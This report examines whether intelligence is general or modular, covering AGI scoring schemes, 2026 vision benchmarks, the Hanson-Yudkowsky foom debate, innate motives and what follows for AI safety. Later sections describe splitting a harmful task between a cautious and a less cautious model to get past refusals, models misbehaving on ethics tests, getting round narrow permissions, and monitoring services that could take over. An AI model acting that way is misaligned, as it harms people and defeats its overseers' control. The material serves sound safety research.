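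Factors found in people may not carry over to machines either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used to train them. A factor analysis of those systems could therefore find a strong general factor that measured little more than computing power. GPT-5 also scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a profile that would be very unusual in a person.

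Hendrycks and colleagues call their domains "core cognitive components" and compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This language suggests mechanisms, but they don't argue that each domain has one behind it. They accept that the domains depend on one another. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, cite Marr and say that their list covers what a system can do, not how it does it. They don't test short-term and long-term memory separately because that division describes human brains and may not apply to AI.

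The second position is safer, but it still assumes that faculties chosen from research on people will predict how well a machine does real work. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to show this.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Suppose a machine scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in storing long-term memories. Its arithmetic mean, the measure Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 900/10, or 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example. They warn that such a machine would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing its whole profile along with the total.

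Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a single score that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The *s*ᵢ are the scores in *n* domains, and *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which penalizes weak scores more, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes them more again. For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58% when *p* is 1 (a point more than the original total), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and almost nothing at −0.5 and −1. The final score is the average over *p* from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

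GPT-5 scores 16% despite having a zero because Fourati replaces each zero with one part in a million, so that a single zero doesn't cancel out the other scores. With that substitution, the geometric mean in the first example is about 25%, not zero. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would have raised GPT-5's final score from 16% to about 36%.

The score depends even more on how we divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 0% on memory storage and 40% on retrieval, which are separate domains. If we merge them into one memory domain with a score of 20%, the arithmetic mean for the same machine rises only from 57% to 61%, but Fourati's score jumps from 24% to about 54%. The formula does work with any list of abilities, which Fourati presents as an advantage, but the result then depends heavily on the list being right. If the boundaries come from factors that don't match separate mechanisms, an average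 that drops sharply for every zero makes the problem worse.

Fourati justifies the penalty by arguing that abilities depend on one another, as when a poor working memory limits reasoning. This is true of only some abilities. A deaf adult with perfect scores in the other nine domains and a zero in auditory processing would get about 38% on Fourati's scale, which is far too low to be a sensible measure of general intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100, but he could not live independently. How much a missing ability matters depends on what the person or machine has to do and whether something else can take its place.

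### Reaching the same result by other means

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that compensate for a model's weak or missing abilities. For example, a model that can't store memories can keep a long record of its work in its context, and a model that remembers facts unreliably can look them up. The researchers think these workarounds hide the weaknesses and create a brittle illusion of generality.

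*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that how a machine comes to resemble a human mind should not decide whether it counts as AGI. Human minds rely on neurons, but nobody thinks a machine must have them. The post also accuses Hendrycks and colleagues of using theories about people to limit what counts as intelligence in convenient ways. They define AGI in terms of matching an adult's proficiency, and a machine that can always produce the right fact seems proficient, wherever it stores that fact.

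Hendrycks and colleagues have a better argument, which is that a long context is expensive and breaks down when a task requires weeks of experience. This is a claim about results, so researchers can test it without deciding what counts as real memory. They could give a machine a month of work for one client, then see whether it still follows a preference the client mentioned once on the first day. If it does so as reliably as a good employee, and at a reasonable cost, its lack of a separate storage ability does not matter in practice.

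Substitutes do make it harder to tell what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their tools, but point out that a machine with internet access could pass a test of historical knowledge by searching. They suggest giving the people in the comparison the same tools. That would make the comparison fair, but the test would no longer measure memory, because a person with a search engine would pass it too.

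A low score can mislead for a similar reason. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models did worse than most people on a test of reasoning about visual patterns. The same models scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people, when given the puzzles as written descriptions. They apparently had trouble seeing the puzzles, but a grader would have marked them down for reasoning.

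### How uneven the best models are now

Vision was still the main weakness in late 2026, though a much smaller one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They took questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right, and wrote three close variants of each. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people had scored 90.8% on the original questions, so the best models now outperform a typical person even on a test designed around models' mistakes.

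Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Its success rate of 97.8% per try would have given it only about 70% (0.978 to the power of 16) if its mistakes had been scattered at random. It evidently gets nearly all the questions right every time and a few wrong nearly every time.

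Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly mistakes about position or direction and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3.1 in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a harder test of visual intuition, similarly attributed 53% of failures to perception, 41% to working out what the picture only implied, and just 5% to abstract reasoning.

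People and AI models find different tasks hard. In Kelly and colleagues' larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A list that groups tasks by how people's scores vary may therefore group them badly for machines.

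Vision in these models is also made up of multiple abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, beat it at perceiving colour. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models judged distances and positions in scenes after an imagined movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% on questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, compared with 71.3% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. GPT-6 Astra has no built-in module for geometry.

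Even a narrow entry such as "object counting" may be too broad to describe a machine. If a model lacked an ability, it should fail all four versions of a question that depends on it, but Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. When the 12 best models made a mistake in a set of four, they usually missed only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, while the other three together caused few mistakes. Something about that version made them fail, and a score for spatial reasoning would not show what it was.

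## What the answer implies for AI forecasts and safety

People have used theories of how the mind is organised to predict how fast AI will improve, what goals it will have, and how easily engineers could inspect it or remove a dangerous ability. For example, if intelligence is a large collection of separate tools, an AI might have to acquire them one by one, which would give everyone else time to keep up.

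### Many tools or a few insights

The economist Robin Hanson took roughly that view in a debate with Yudkowsky, held on a blog in 2008 and before an audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI rapidly improving itself until it is far more capable than anything else. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

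Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", by which he meant general ways of learning and reasoning, such as looking for causes. He thought a few deep insights could supply most of it. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size and have much the same divisions as chimpanzee brains, so a few changes in design may explain most of the difference in intelligence. He also cited the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.

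Yudkowsky's other main argument was about feedback. An AI that improves its own design also gets better at improving it. A $100 bond that pays 5% a year shows how much difference feedback can make. An owner who spends the interest receives $250 over 50 years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate earns about $1,047. Interest that is spent adds up linearly, *y* = *mt*, but a reinvested total grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Yudkowsky did not expect such a simple equation to describe a real AI, and he knew that feedback can stop. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once and then has nothing left to improve.

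Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He thought humans had outdone chimpanzees by accumulating culture, and that test scores might be correlated because of some overall feature of brain chemistry. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

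But the number of parts in a mind does not determine how suddenly it can improve. Yudkowsky himself had described the mind as a system of many interdependent parts, and such a system can improve suddenly when it gains a missing part. Suppose a project requires five abilities, and an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the fifth. Its chance of finishing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. If its chance at the fifth also reaches 90%, its chance of finishing rises to 59%. A single general learner, by contrast, may improve gradually as engineers give it more data and computing power. Hanson's forecast therefore depends more on how evenly discoveries arrive, and how easily rivals can copy them, than on whether the mind is modular.

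### How the predictions have fared

Both men also made more specific predictions, and later events bear on several of them.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | LLMs have far surpassed it |
| Will computer copies of human brains come before other advanced AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Other AI is far ahead |
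| Will AI projects share their improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | Very little | Most leading models are transformers, and improvements spread |
| Does advanced AI need enormous computing power? | Yes | No, a 2008 desktop might be enough for a human-level mind | The best models have needed enormous amounts |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* (2023) scores these predictions and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, though some readers of the post disagreed about sharing. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but this works best when both networks started training from the same weights. Engineers usually can't move a fact from one language model into another, separately trained one.

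The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without human games, as evidence that an AI could discard centuries of human skill. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. LLMs fit Hanson's emphasis on content, since they learn from a large share of what people have written. But they learn it through one general training procedure, whereas Hanson had admired a project that entered facts by hand. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that developers have changed the architecture and data of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and added reasoning and agents, as well as enlarging it, while staying on the same branch of technology. Progress has therefore needed both a powerful general design and many smaller improvements.

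The main disagreement is still open. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) raised its forecast for that year's progress and noted that AI speeds up further progress as it becomes more useful in AI research. Yudkowsky described this kind of feedback, although it now happens in large companies and their data centres rather than in a small basement project.

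Hanson never denied that AI could make the economy grow much faster. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues that the main reason to expect one project to get far ahead of the rest is that AI progress might come in unusually large lumps. Rapid progress by several companies together would be consistent with his view, while one company leaving the others far behind would support Yudkowsky's.

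### Innate motives and learned concepts

If human motives depend on innate circuits, a machine could learn everything people know without wanting what they want. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that there is a limit to what such circuits can do. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares evolution to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer could attach a goal to the AI's concept of a tree, but the concept does not exist before training, and nobody knows where in the network it will form. Applied to the fear of death, the argument runs:

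1. People learn the concept of death, and it probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain.
2. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death.
3. It cannot do so without some way to find the concept.
4. So the genome cannot make people fear death directly, and the same is true of many other values and biases.

Laurence and Margolis would reject the first step for any concept they consider innate. The argument also doesn't rule out indirect methods. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits can train the rest of the brain without finding any concept in it. For example, a crude detector in a toddler's brainstem might respond to a snake's slithering movement and make her heart race. Another part of her brain would learn to predict this reaction from whatever she is thinking, so that later the word "snake" is enough to trigger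 it. The genome would supply the detector and a learning rule, and experience would connect them to the concept. A fear of death might develop in a similar way from innate reactions to pain, falling and separation, but this is hard to test.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, which holds that human values grow out of simple innate rewards. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised it in *The heritability of human values* (2022), using evidence from behaviour genetics that people's genes influence their values. That evidence does not show that the genome specifies the values themselves, because a gene that makes somebody more sensitive to pain, or to other people's approval, could also change what she comes to value. One reader commented on Miller's post that describing the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult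 likes or wants might take millions or billions. Thousands of lines would still be enough for many specialised drives.

Supporters of the universal learning hypothesis put more weight on upbringing. They expect similar learning algorithms with similar experiences to produce similar minds. One proposal is to raise AIs in simulated worlds without letting them know the worlds are simulated. Designs that behave well in a world without computers would move on to more advanced worlds, and eventually to the real one.

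An AI might guess that it is in a simulation, however, since people have wondered whether they are in one. Also, under the hypothesis, a newborn has a reward system as well as a learning algorithm. Two children may learn very different values in the same home if one enjoys company and the other is indifferent to it. Likewise, a machine whose rewards differ from a human's could learn from a human upbringing without coming to care about people.

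These theories don't imply that intelligence alone produces concern for others. A language model can learn from its training text how a miser and a philanthropist would each spend a bonus, but this knowledge doesn't make it favor either choice. Developers try to instill concern for others through further training.

### Whether a trained character carries over

Training would be a poor substitute for innate motives if it affected only situations like those in the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in older versions of the company's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act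 and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Giving advice is quite different from choosing one's own actions, so this is good evidence that trained values can carry over to new situations. But they often fail to. Anthropic's interpretability team has written that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

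This doesn't show that the model has a separate module for behaviour in each context. If all the examples of honesty in its training concern business, "be honest" and "be honest in business" fit them equally well, so even an undivided network could learn the narrower rule. People can also fail to transfer what they have learned, as Gick and Holyoak's participants did when they didn't apply the fortress story to the tumour problem. Conversely, a modular system might have one part for honesty that every other part uses, so changing it would affect behaviour everywhere.

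Developers therefore have to test a model's character in unfamiliar situations, whatever they believe about its architecture. The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it helps to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it.

### Removing a dangerous ability

Engineers could study a separable part on its own, monitor what passes in and out of it, and disable it if it did something dangerous. But a part can specialise in a job without being the only part that can do it. In one of the models that Han and colleagues studied, setting the specialised neurons to their average values left most answers correct. To remove an ability, engineers have to make sure the rest of the network cannot supply it.

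In 2024 Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which separates knowledge during training. Ordinarily, each training example can change weights throughout a network. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is

Δ*w* = −η *m*(*x*) ∂*L*/∂*w*

As before, η is the step size and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the gradient. The new term, *m*(*x*), is a mask that depends on the example *x* and is either 0 or 1 for each weight. Suppose a text about viruses would normally change one weight in the main network by 0.2 and one in a reserved section by 0.3. If the mask is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the text changes only the weight in the reserved section. Engineers can delete that section after training.

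In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 through one half of the compressed code, and 5 to 9 through the other. A new network given only the second half could not redraw the digits 0 to 4 properly.

With language models, they found related material tended to collect in the reserved section even when nobody had labelled it. A likely reason is that once the section handles a subject well, the rest of the network has fewer errors to correct and so learns less about that subject. Karmiloff-Smith thought specialised patches of cortex develop in a similar way. The effect is useful because nobody can label every dangerous sentence in a huge collection of text.

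Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a language model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to reserved weights, and then deleted those weights. When some articles were mislabelled, this method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than leaving the articles labelled as biology out of training. The model also needed seven times as many retraining steps to recover its biology as a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard method.

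These experiments show that engineers can create removable parts even if ordinary training does not. But the models were tiny by current standards, and a capable model might work out the missing knowledge or read it in a textbook a user supplied. The method also suits subjects such as biology better than abilities such as deception. To deceive somebody, a model has to plan ahead and understand what that person believes. It needs the same skills to teach or negotiate, so deleting them would remove much of what makes the model useful.

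### Many services instead of one agent

Engineers can also divide abilities among separate systems. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many bounded services instead of a single agent that pursues broad goals. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) quotes some of Drexler's examples, including interpreting people's requests, suggesting ways to carry them out, and testing and monitoring other systems. Learning a task and doing it would be separate services. Each service's job would be so narrow that the service would be unlikely to try to take over the world to do it. Progress could still be fast, because some services would improve others without any one program rewriting itself.

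The critics Hanson quotes doubted that this arrangement could compete with a single agent. To cure cancer, people would have to divide the work into narrower goals and check that each was safe. Peter McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or months. Rohin Shah expected services to come first but a single agent to outperform them later, because networks trained on a whole task had already done better than systems that engineers had divided into stages. Richard Ngo thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive.

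Hanson replied that people have often overestimated how much economies and software would depend on a few huge units. Firms tend to handle work themselves when it needs close coordination, and to buy other things from specialists.

A single language model can now translate, write software and recognise what is in a picture, which supports Shah's prediction. Engineers can still give a general model a narrow job, a deadline and limited permissions. But these restrictions are weaker safeguards than a lack of ability, because a model that gets round them already has the skills to do something else.

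Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. Suppose one service writes headlines, another predicts how many people will click on each, and a third publishes the headlines with the highest predictions. Each does a harmless job, but together, without anyone asking them to, they may mislead and frighten readers.

People can also combine safe systems deliberately. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt split harmful tasks between two language models. A strong model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker, less cautious model did the rest. Together they succeeded far more often than either alone.

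Drexler's proposal therefore needs a person or service to monitor how its services interact. The monitor would have to connect information from almost any subject to notice that a few innocent-looking requests among thousands belong to one dangerous plan. Fodor thought no encapsulated module could do this, so even the safest collection of narrow services might still need something much more general to supervise it.
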